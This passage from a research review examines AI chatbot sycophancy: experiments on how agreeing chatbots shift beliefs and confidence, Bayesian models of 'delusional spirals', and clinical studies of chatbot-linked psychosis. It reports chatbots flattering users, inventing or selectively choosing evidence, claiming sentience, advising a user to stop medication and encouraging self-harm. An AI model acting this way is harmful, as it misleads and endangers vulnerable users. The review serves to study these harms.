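| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Players who used the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident, and 94% of them were wrong. The confirming chatbot had misled people even though all its triples obeyed the rule. A fifth version praised players enthusiastically but had no instructions about triples, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Flattery alone therefore did not make players find the rule less often than they did with ordinary GPT-5.1, although the experiment was too small to rank the two.

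The mathematics behind the game explains how confidence can grow without any progress toward the truth. Write *h* for a possible rule, *d₀* for the first triple and *d₁* for the one the chatbot shows next. Suppose that players guess each rule as often as their beliefs make it likely, and that the chatbot then picks a triple typical of the guess. If the players update by Bayes' theorem and assume that the triple is unfiltered, then:

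average of p(*h* | *d₀*, *d₁*) = p(*h* | *d₀*)

The left side is the players' average belief in a rule after the new triple, and the right side is their average belief before it. The two are equal because, across all players, the chatbot's triples follow exactly the pattern that the players' own beliefs predicted, so the players learn nothing as a group. But a player who guessed "up by two" sees example after example of numbers going up by two and becomes surer of that guess. Triples chosen using the true rule would eventually lead everyone to it.

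Batista and Griffiths concluded that the ordinary and confirming chatbots were equivalent, but their test of how often users discovered the rule was lenient. It treated a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points as too small to matter, so a chatbot whose users found the rule 17% of the time could count as equivalent to one whose users found it 6% of the time. The evidence on confidence is firmer. The ordinary chatbot raised confidence while the contradicting one clearly lowered it, a large difference (d = 0.87). But the game had low stakes, and players had no attachment to their guesses.

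Conlon and Schwardmann tested a much wider range of decisions. Each of 1,510 American adults made ten decisions from a set of 30 that other economists had assembled. Some had a right answer, such as working out a tax bill, while others depended on taste or conscience, such as how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, to talk to an ordinary chatbot, or to talk to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. Conversations lasted about three minutes and began with a message telling the chatbot which way the person leaned.

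The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. When one participant was leaning toward signing up for many counting jobs at 25 cents each, it said this could raise their earnings but warned that repetitive tasks can feel longer than expected. The more sycophantic version told another participant, who was leaning toward few jobs, that the choice was sensible and encouraged them to trust their instinct.

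To measure whether such conversations drove people apart, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the two sides:

change in divergence = change among people leaning up − change among people leaning down

The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning toward the higher option, such as more counting jobs, by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning toward the lower option by 0.103. Together, these shifts narrowed the gap between the two sides by about 0.22 standard deviations. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03, so three minutes of somewhat one-sided advice closed about a fifth of it. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap narrowed by only 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero. The extra agreement removed nearly all of the convergence but did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone.

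The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 decisions, but the convergence was at least marginally significant in only ten. In one decision, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, it widened the gap, and that result was close to statistically significant. The size of the overall convergence is also somewhat uncertain, because three of the decisions offered only two options, and a conversation can narrow the gap on these simply by making people's choices more random. When the researchers used people's certainty about which option was better instead of their choices, the overall convergence fell to 0.13 standard deviations.

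Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would make choices diverge. Only 10% predicted convergence as large as Conlon and Schwardmann found. The researchers answered questions about sycophancy before making their predictions, which may have encouraged some of them to expect harm.

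People became more certain of their decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot, by 0.16 standard deviations on questions with a right answer and 0.13 on those without. Some of this confidence was justified, since errors on questions with a right answer shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. On decisions without a right answer, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further, by 0.20 standard deviations. It did not make choices more extreme, but it made the two sides diverge by 0.12 standard deviations in how confident they were that the best choice lay in the direction of their original leaning. The ordinary chatbot did not widen this gap.

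### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments asked different questions of different chatbots, as the table shows.

| Experiments | Comparison group | Ordinary chatbot | Agreeing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity | More extreme and more certain |
| Cheng, Lee and colleagues | Critical replies | Not tested | More convinced of being in the right |
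| Batista and Griffiths | Chatbots that chose triples differently | More confident and rarely right | Much the same as the ordinary chatbot |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral chatbot | Not tested | No more certain, but less satisfied with social contact |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Choices converged | Choices no further apart, but confidence diverged |

The results conflict partly because the comparison groups differ. In the three-week study, an agreeing chatbot seemed to make people more certain than a challenging one did, but no more certain than a neutral one did. The large effect on people in a quarrel might also shrink if the comparison were a neutral chatbot. The additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests this, since agreement did not increase blame. But someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more, and the team did not repeat the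 measures that Cheng, Lee and colleagues used. The choice of comparison cannot explain everything, because Rathje's agreeing chatbot hardened political views even compared with a chat about pets, which should not have affected those views.

There is good evidence that how strongly the chatbot agrees also matters. When Conlon and Schwardmann added one sentence to the chatbot's instructions, most of the convergence disappeared, so their participants were not immune to sycophancy. Similarly, Rathje found that the agreeing chatbot hardened views but the unmodified one did not.

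The number game is the exception, since ordinary GPT-5.1 affected players much as the confirming version did. One likely reason is that the chatbot gave players little except examples. When a person asks about savings, a chatbot that mostly agrees can still mention a risk that counts against their view, but a triple that fits the player's guess can't include such a caveat. If the parent asks for cases in which a vaccine harmed a child, the replies may resemble the confirming triples, whereas the chatbot has more reason to mention both sides if she asks whether to vaccinate.

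A chatbot's ordinary behaviour also depends on the topic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison quotes, found sycophancy in 9% of personal-guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. So an ordinary chatbot may be fairly balanced about a stock fund but much less so about a marriage. This makes the instructions in the quarrel experiments less artificial than they look, since the chatbot they produced endorsed people about as often as commercial ones did.

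People may also react differently when a topic touches their identity or past conduct. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral decisions and the others, but their estimate for moral decisions was imprecise. It showed convergence of 0.07 standard deviations, plus or minus about 0.14, so some divergence remains possible. Those decisions also concerned things like small gifts to strangers, not whether participants had wronged a friend. But gun control and abortion matter a great deal to many Americans, and the unmodified chatbot did not significantly harden opinions on such topics, so an emotive subject alone doesn't seem to be enough to harden them. To isolate the effect of the topic, researchers would need to study both quarrels and investments with the same chatbots and comparison groups.

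A chatbot can also change people's attitudes without changing their choices. In a single experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in confidence but not in choices, so measuring only choices would have missed the reinforcement. This helps to reconcile their results with Rathje's finding that agreement raises certainty. It does not explain why the results for ordinary chatbots differed between the number game and the 30 decisions, because people's confidence did not diverge in the 30 decisions either. Agreement can also affect more than what people say about themselves, since it reduced the number of participants who apologised in their messages.

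The information in the conversation best explains the overall pattern. Rathje and colleagues tested this directly in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies. Some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated people or objected to what they said. People who talked to an agreeing chatbot ended up more extreme than those who talked to a disagreeing one only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Because the experiment again compared an agreeing chatbot with a disagreeing one, it shows that one-sided facts matter but not how far the agreeing chatbot shifted people's views by itself.

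Tone can have some influence of its own. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received search results for or against ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information strongly affected participants' attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew about ranked-choice voting.

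In the 30 decisions, people converged more when the ordinary chatbot stated more facts, gave a larger share of opposing arguments, or mentioned a number close to the correct answer. Longer conversations did not bring people closer together, so the extra time to think was probably not responsible. There was also no sign that praise made people more willing to accept criticism. These findings are correlations within conversations that participants helped to steer, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between the randomly assigned groups.

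Most of the chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, yet people moved the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. They found no evidence for another possible explanation, that opposing arguments carry more weight because people have not thought of them. In line with their suggestion, people who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for those who used it less often. But frequent users differ from other people in many ways, and the experiment did not measure how much flattery users expected.

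Information also explains less of a chatbot's effect when the subject is a quarrel. The chatbot has only one person's account, so it can add few facts about what happened. It can still bring up how the other person might see the matter, but the agreeing replies in the *Science* experiments did so less often than the critical ones. Leaving out the other person's view may have affected participants more than the praise did, but the experiments did not vary the two separately.

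### Whether people want more agreement

Several of the experiments suggest that people would seek out stronger agreement, which matters if it has stronger effects. Participants in the quarrel experiments rated agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and were 13% more inclined to return to the agreeing chatbot. Rathje's participants also preferred agreeing chatbots to disagreeing ones.

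In the fifth study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeing chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

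Conlon and Schwardmann found a limit to this preference. Their participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though only marginally significantly so. The ordinary chatbot already agreed with them a good deal, so people may like about as much agreement as they now get, but not more. People may also want different things from a chatbot when choosing an investment than when upset about a friend. Participants were keener to talk to a chatbot about decisions that had a right answer than about moral ones.

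Companies do not appear to be making their chatbots more agreeable, at least for decisions like these. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 opening messages, one for each leaning on each decision, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less one-sided than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less one-sided than the more sycophantic version. One-sidedness showed no significant trend among models released since 2024. The comparison covers only the first reply to each message, so a model that starts out fairly balanced could still become more agreeable as a user keeps returning to the same fear.

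## Can agreement mislead a perfectly rational user who knows about it?

Researchers can't easily run an experiment on a parent who returns to the same fear a hundred times, so Chandra and colleagues simulated one. Their simulated user never skims, forgets or thinks wishfully, and she updates her belief by Bayes' theorem after every reply. If agreement can lead even her to a false belief, careless thinking cannot be the whole explanation. Chandra and colleagues then repeated the simulations with a user who knows that chatbots flatter people, which is what a warning label would tell her.

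### One round of conversation

The conversation concerns a single fact with two possible values, such as whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous. In the simulations it is always safe. The user starts at 50%, and each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
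2. The chatbot privately draws two new pieces of evidence, like two headlines from that day's news. Each is alarming with a probability of 2/5, since the vaccine is safe. If it were dangerous, the probability would be 3/5.
3. The chatbot sends her one report.
4. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

In an impartial reply, the chatbot passes on one of the two headlines at random. In a sycophantic reply, it gives whatever report, true or invented, would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. The chatbot has no information about whether the vaccine is safe and no goal of turning her against it. If she says in the next round that the vaccine is safe, a sycophantic reply will support that instead.

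Chandra and colleagues call a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% confident of the falsehood at any point within 100 rounds, even if she later recovers. They chose a level of confidence at which someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination appointment. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1.

### A user who trusts the chatbot

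The first simulated user is naive only in that she believes every reply is impartial. An alarming report multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5 and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5, so her belief depends on how many more alarming reports than reassuring ones she has received. The model's parameters imply that a surplus of 12 takes her from even odds to about 130 to 1, or a 99.2% probability of danger. A surplus of 11 takes her to 98.9%, just short of 99%.

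Only 40% of an impartial chatbot's reports are alarming, so its chance of producing such a surplus is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, even if the conversation never ends.

If the chatbot always flatters and can make things up, she gets an alarming report whenever she voices the fear. The chance that the next report is alarming therefore equals her current belief. Her belief starts at 50%, rises to 60% after one alarming report and reaches 69% after two. If the first reports are reassuring, it falls just as fast. In the simulations, half of these users became convinced of the falsehood and the other half became convinced of the truth.

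Made-up reports can mislead people even without flattery, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that sometimes made up reports at random. If all its reports were random, about 23% of users would cross the threshold within 100 rounds by chance alone (this figure is also calculated). The sycophantic chatbot caused more spirals than the random one at every value of π above zero.

At a π of 0.5, a naive user has about a 31% chance of eventually reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π at 50–70% for real chatbots, based on how often models changed disputed answers in SycEval, but many of those changes were corrections. Batista and Griffiths note that models went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases, and with π at that level, fewer than 6% of naive users would ever spiral. Neither 50–70% nor 14.7% is a good measure of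 π, because backing down in an argument is different from choosing evidence to please someone.

The result also depends on the user's initial belief and on what she types, and what she types can matter more. A parent who puts the chance of danger at one in five has only about a 1% chance of spiralling, even with a chatbot that always flatters and freely invents. In the model, she would begin by calling the vaccine safe four times out of five, and the chatbot would agree. But a real parent with this much doubt might mention it every time. If she trusts the chatbot, fifteen alarming replies in a row would then raise her estimate of the danger from 20% to just over 99%.

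Batista and Griffiths analyze a milder flatterer, which supplies evidence as if the user's stated opinion were true. When the parent says that the vaccine is dangerous, this chatbot would send an alarming report 60% of the time instead of every time. Oddly, this is worse for her. She starts out 20% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, and because average belief never changes in their equation, it implies that a long enough conversation has a 20% chance of making her certain of the danger. The stronger flatterer quickly amplifies whichever opinion she states more often, which at that starting belief is that the vaccine is safe.

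### When the chatbot can only tell the truth

Developers might try to solve the problem by preventing chatbots from inventing evidence. Chandra and colleagues simulated this restriction with a chatbot that had to share one of two true headlines but could choose the more flattering one.

Suppose every reply is sycophantic. If the user says that the vaccine is dangerous, the chatbot can send her an alarming report unless both headlines are reassuring, so she gets one 64% of the time. If she says that it is safe, she gets an alarming report only when both headlines are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. Writing *p* for her belief that the vaccine is dangerous:

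chance of an alarming report = 0.16 + 0.48 × *p*

When the user's belief is at 50%, the chance of an alarming report is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot, so flattery has no effect on average. As her belief rises, so does that chance. It passes one half when her belief passes about 71%, and from then on the reports tend to take her further from the truth instead of back toward it. Receiving three more alarming reports than reassuring ones is enough to put her at 77%. With an impartial chatbot, the chance stays at 40% whatever she believes, so the reports always tend to move her toward the truth.

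Preventing the chatbot from making things up would reduce the calculated share of naive users who eventually reach 99% confidence in the falsehood from 50% to about 15%.

In the simulations, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot even at a π of 0.1, but at such low rates they are usually temporary. If fewer than about 42% of replies are sycophantic, even a user who is certain of the falsehood receives more reassuring reports than alarming ones. She can reach 99% confidence in the falsehood through bad luck and would then probably drift back if she kept talking, but Chandra and colleagues would still count her as a catastrophic case.

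### A user who expects flattery

The informed user knows exactly how the chatbot picks both kinds of reply. She does not know π and at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After each reply, she revises her beliefs about the vaccine and about π together.

The first round shows how well allowing for flattery can work. Suppose she says that the vaccine is dangerous, and a chatbot that is free to invent gives her an alarming report. She would expect such a report 80% of the time if the vaccine were dangerous and 70% if it were safe. Her odds rise by a factor of 8/7, or 1.14, instead of 1.5, so her belief goes from 50% to only 53%. Her estimate of π rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If the report is reassuring instead, she can give it full weight, because a sycophantic reply would never have contradicted her. Her estimate of π then falls to 0.33.

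A rational user who knows that a chatbot flatters her will discount its agreement and take its disagreement seriously. This is about as good a policy as anyone could follow, but it can still fail when the chatbot flatters only some of the time. For example, she might say that a vaccine is safe, and the chatbot, replying impartially, might happen to cite the more alarming of two reports. She is right to take the report seriously and to trust the chatbot more for contradicting her. But she will then give more weight to its next flattering reply, and a few such coincidences can lead her far from the truth. A chatbot that nearly always flatters seldom contradicts her, so it rarely gains her trust in this way.

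The table compares each combination of user and chatbot with the baseline, which is an always-impartial chatbot.

| User | Chatbot | Conversations that reached 99% confidence in the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Free to invent | Above baseline from π = 0.1, rising to 50% at π = 1 |
| Naive | Limited to true reports | Fewer, but above baseline from π = 0.1 |
| Informed | Free to invent | Above baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then declining; about 1.5% at most |
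| Informed | Limited to true reports | Above baseline from π = 0.2 and rising with π; about 1.5% at most |

Knowing about sycophancy removed most of the danger in the model. The charts of simulated rates have a scale that runs up to 60% for naive users but only 1.5% for informed users. Chandra and colleagues stress the remaining danger because chatbots have so many users, and they quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion people is a million. But the simulated rates are not estimates for real populations, because they describe users who start undecided about a falsehood and discuss it for up to 100 rounds with no other source of information.

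For informed users, the flattering chatbot that could report only true information was more dangerous than the one that could invent it. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the truthful chatbot's flattery is harder to detect. Its reports are also more informative, because it can send an alarming one only if an alarming headline exists. When its first report agrees with her, an informed user should multiply the odds that her belief is true by 1.38, compared with 1.14 for the chatbot that can invent reports. Because she has good reason to trust the truthful chatbot more, its selective reporting can mislead her more.

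Informed users who faced heavy flattery estimated π fairly well on average, and their belief about the vaccine stayed close to 50%. They avoided the delusion but learned almost nothing about the vaccine.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Someone can know a source's strategy and still be influenced by it, though this may seem contradictory. Chandra and colleagues compare their result to a theory from economics that Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) illustrates with a courtroom example.

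A judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He can choose which tests and witnesses to use but must report the full result honestly, and the judge knows all this. She acquits everyone if he investigates nothing, and convicts only the 30 who are guilty if he uncovers the whole truth.

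The prosecutor can do better with a less precise investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that only half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, but that is just enough for her to convict them all. She is certain that the other 40 are innocent.

The judge makes no errors in reasoning. Her average belief in guilt across all 100 cases is 30%, because she puts the probability at 50% for 60 defendants and zero for the other 40. Bayes' theorem requires this average to match her starting belief but does not restrict how her beliefs are spread around it. The prosecutor spreads them so that as many as possible just reach the level at which she convicts.

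The same could happen to the parent who puts the danger at one in five. Suppose she would cancel the appointment if she came to think danger at least as likely as safety. A source meant to make her cancel, with evidence designed the way the prosecutor designs his, could succeed 40% of the time even if she knew its purpose.

However, the courtroom example explains less about people who become certain. If the judge needed 99% confidence to convict, the prosecutor could obtain at most 30.3 convictions per 100 defendants, hardly more than if he revealed everything. A similar limit applies to the informed user. Suppose 500 users like her ask about a dangerous vaccine and 500 ask about a safe one, and their chatbots' sycophancy rates vary as widely as she expects. If her assumptions are correct, at least 99% of the users who reach 99% confidence that their vaccine is dangerous must be right. At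 most 500 can be right, so only about five can be wrong, or 1% of those asking about the safe vaccine.

This ceiling follows from Bayes' theorem and holds for any chatbot strategy. It applies to the average over all values of π, so the rate at a particular value can be higher. The ceiling rises quickly when people act on less confidence, reaching 11% for a threshold of 90%. The large effects in Chandra and colleagues' simulations therefore come from users who reason correctly from a false assumption. Their informed users are also vulnerable, but only slightly, to becoming nearly certain of something false.

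The chatbot also differs from the prosecutor in not arguing for a fixed conclusion. It supports whatever the user has just said, so any steady drift in her beliefs comes from the feedback loop between her opinions and its replies. Real conversations provide some evidence of such a loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed about 390,000 messages between chatbots and users who had expressed delusions. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the messages much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. The data are observational, so they cannot show that the chatbots caused the beliefs or that the users were reasoning as Bayes' theorem requires.

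### Would real people do worse?

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal users as an upper bound on how robust people could be. They argue that if even a perfect reasoner can spiral, we should not be surprised when ordinary people do. This is plausible for an ordinary person with exactly the same information as the simulated user, but that case alone is not enough to support the argument.

Because the model measures robustness by how often people become nearly certain of a falsehood, less rational users can score as more robust. Someone who ignored the chatbot would never make this error. A naive but stubborn user who moved her log-odds only half as far after each report would be much safer from it, since she would need a surplus of 23 alarming reports instead of 12 to become nearly certain. Rational updating makes beliefs as accurate as possible on average, but that can mean accepting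 a small risk of being badly wrong.

Unlike the simulated user, people also have other sources of information. Suppose a naive user of the truthful flatterer also hears one unfiltered report per round from another source, such as a doctor or a newspaper. By calculation, the point at which reports begin to lead her away from the truth rises from 71% to about 92%. With two outside reports per round, there is no such point. Friends can also help if they are willing to disagree, though a parent whose friends share her fear would gain much less.

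The simulated user cannot end the conversation either. A real parent might close the app after three exchanges, or continue for weeks because she enjoys the agreement, so the freedom to stop could make people more or less safe. In the model, the chatbot also receives new evidence in every round. If a real chatbot described the same allergic reaction ten times, a person would probably not count it as ten reactions.

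*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds a tendency for the user to return to a stable belief even when she is not talking to the chatbot. If her scepticism outweighs the feedback from a flattering assistant, she behaves as a rational Bayesian would. With stronger feedback, the true and the false belief can both become stable, and a user who has settled into the false one has difficulty leaving it. Spiralling in this model therefore depends on the strength of both the user's scepticism and the chatbot's flattery, but the model does not show how strong either is in real people.

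Other differences make real people more vulnerable. The simulated informed user knows the probability of every kind of reply and remembers what she said before each one, which she needs to tell agreement from disagreement. A warning that chatbots "may be sycophantic" gives people none of these probabilities. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two men who spiralled during long conversations, both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery and continued anyway. The simulated user therefore shows how much protection is possible for someone who understands the flattery precisely and applies that knowledge without error, but she is a poor guide to what a brief warning can achieve.

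### Subtracting the flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann propose a more optimistic model to explain why sycophantic advice brought people's choices closer together in their experiment. They assume that users are accustomed to flattery and correct for it.

Their chatbot has some evidence about a quantity and wants both to report it accurately and to please the user. It compromises by shifting its message toward her leaning:

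message = evidence + β × *d*

Here *d* is +1 if the user leans toward a higher answer and −1 if she leans toward a lower one, and β is the amount of sycophancy. The user knows the average of β but not its exact value, so she subtracts the average shift and combines the result with her earlier belief.

Suppose the parent thinks a vaccine causes 30 severe reactions per million doses, and her neighbour thinks it causes 10. The chatbot's evidence points to 15. With a β of 5, it tells the parent 20 and the neighbour 10. Both expect a shift of 5 and correct for it, so both infer that the evidence points to 15. If each then averages 15 with their own estimate, the parent ends at 22.5 and the neighbour at 12.5. The gap between them narrows from 20 to 10, as it would have with an honest chatbot.

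In general:

change in the gap = *w* × [2 × (β − expected β) − initial gap]

The weight *w* is the share of a user's final answer that comes from the corrected advice. It is smaller when the chatbot's evidence is poor or its sycophancy is hard to predict. If users judge the sycophancy correctly, the middle term is zero and the gap narrows. If the chatbot is more sycophantic than they expect, they mistake the excess for evidence. With a β of 10 and an expected β of 5, the gap in the example would narrow only to 15. It would widen only if β exceeded its expected value by more than 10, half the initial gap.

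This fits the experiment's main results: extra sycophancy removed most of the convergence, and less frequent AI users converged less. But Conlon and Schwardmann did not measure what users expected, so the evidence for decoding is indirect. They also found no significant difference in convergence between participants' first five and last five decisions, so there is no clear sign that people got better at decoding during the study.

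A naive user does worse in Chandra and colleagues' model than in Conlon and Schwardmann's, mainly because of what each chatbot can send. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot always includes its evidence in the message, so even a user who expects no flattery learns something. With a β of 5, the parent and her neighbour would still move closer together if they took its numbers at face value. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot can send an invented report, which would contain no evidence even after the user subtracted the flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's model also describes a single exchange, while the spiral depends on each reply affecting what the user says next.

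The two models give more similar results for informed users. In the simulations, these users also correct for sycophancy successfully on average, and most end up near the truth or where they started. The spirals occur in a small share of conversations, so an average can hide them. Conlon and Schwardmann's result is therefore compatible with a small risk for people who talk to a chatbot for a long time.

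Companies may not stop their models from flattering users just because users know about it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) offers an economic explanation of sycophancy in which the company commits in advance to how its model will answer, and the user knows that policy. In practice, companies often change their models without users knowing how. When OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, a user who had learned to correct for the old version would have corrected too little for the new one.

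## What happens when chatbots take part in delusional beliefs?

In 2025, *The New York Times* reported that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks had both come to doubt what ChatGPT was telling them but kept talking to it.

Torres, a New York accountant with no history of mental illness, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets. After a breakup, he asked it about the idea that reality is a computer simulation and came to believe he was trapped in one. The chatbot advised him to stop taking prescribed medication, use more ketamine and cut his social ties, according to a case summary in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how safely models respond to deluded users. It also told him that he would not fall from a 19-storey building if he truly believed he could fly. When Torres accused it of lying, it said it had manipulated him and gave him a new mission to expose the deception, which he also believed.

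Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto, also had no history of mental illness. A question about pi led to more than 300 hours of conversation, during which he became convinced that he had invented a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked ChatGPT dozens of times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

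When Torres and Brooks began to doubt the chatbot, both asked it about their doubts. Its answer made Torres's suspicion part of his delusion, while Brooks overcame his by asking elsewhere. Journalists hear mostly about dramatic cases, so these two may not be typical.

### Inside the chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some had answered public calls for volunteers, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group. The researchers left out logs that showed no delusions, so the study cannot show how common conversations involving delusions are. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

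After reading samples, the researchers drew up 28 codes for what a message might do, such as express isolation or dismiss counterevidence. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check every message against the codes. The model's agreement with human raters was 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the raters' agreement with one another was 0.61, so the percentages are rough.

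The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, for instance by describing an idea as worth billions. They claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. More than 70% of their messages were sycophantic, but this category includes summarising what the user has just said, which a good listener also does. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, which uses the same logs, reports that chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. The chatbots' higher rate does not show that they were leading the users, since a long reply has more room for an endorsement than a short question.

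Moore and colleagues also counted how many messages followed each message in a conversation, adjusting for how far along the conversation already was. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. They also lasted longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient or told the user that their ideas had grand significance. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also prompt them. Once a user had expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so within the next three messages, so it was often following the user's lead.

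The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 participants died by suicide.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger but less detailed collection of 185 reports that people sent to the Human Line Project. About half the people wrote about themselves, and the other half wrote about a relative, partner or friend. Clinicians judged that 102 reports clearly described delusions. In 50 of these, the chatbot had validated the beliefs.

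Only 32% of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but the form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses, so this figure does not show that most of these people had been well. Among people reporting on themselves, 55% reported one, although only 8% reported a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. Nobody checked the reports against medical records. The support group also supplied some of Moore's logs, so the two studies may include some of the same people.

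### What hospital records add

Hospital records avoid some of this self-selection. Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee published the largest such study in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. They searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 28 of these patients, or 0.013%, had psychosis that the researchers linked to chatbot use.

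A Chinese news report, 刘霞's *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状* (2026), explains how the researchers arrived at that number. A keyword search and manual screening identified 73 patients diagnosed with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Chatbot use had apparently worsened the symptoms of 28. Another 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes showed no evidence that they had used it. Chatbot use seemed to have made no difference to the remaining 17.

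Of the 28 patients whom chatbots had apparently made worse, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with eight (29%) of those who only had delusions about AI. The 61% comes from a very small group, and it does not mean that most people in a first episode have been harmed by a chatbot. To show that first-episode patients are at higher risk, researchers would also need to know how many of the hospital's other patients with psychosis were in a first episode.

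A first episode doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot caused it. The researchers classified the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 cases, as the object of the delusion in 21%, and as a catalyst of new symptoms in three (about 11%). So in at least 14 of the 17 first episodes, they did not think the chatbot had brought on the symptoms. A person can be ill for weeks or months before first seeing a doctor, and may talk to a chatbot throughout that time.

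The researchers also had a category for cases in which user and chatbot write a harmful story together, but they put no one in it. This is surprising because Augustin and colleagues consider this joint storytelling the distinctive feature of AI-associated delusions, and Moore's logs contain many examples. The most likely explanation is that doctors' notes record what a patient believes but seldom how a conversation produced that belief.

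Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers pointed to that model's sycophancy. But 57% of the study period also came after the release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in that period. Chatbot use was also growing quickly, and doctors were becoming more likely to ask about it.

A Danish team found 38 patients with apparently harmful chatbot use in the records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness, Neuroscience News reported. That is about 0.07%, five times Vanderbilt's rate, but the Danish count included harms other than psychosis. Doctors there did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the researchers saw only cases that patients happened to mention. The researchers acknowledged that these patients might have gotten worse without chatbots, according to PsyPost.

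Clinicians' impressions differ. The Vanderbilt team began its study after seeing more patients with delusions related to AI. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that he had expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but that it never came.

### Individual patients

Case reports give the detail that these counts lack. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with a dead relative through ChatGPT. She recovered, then relapsed when she went back to the chatbot. She had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which weakens the relapse as evidence against the chatbot, and she had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder.

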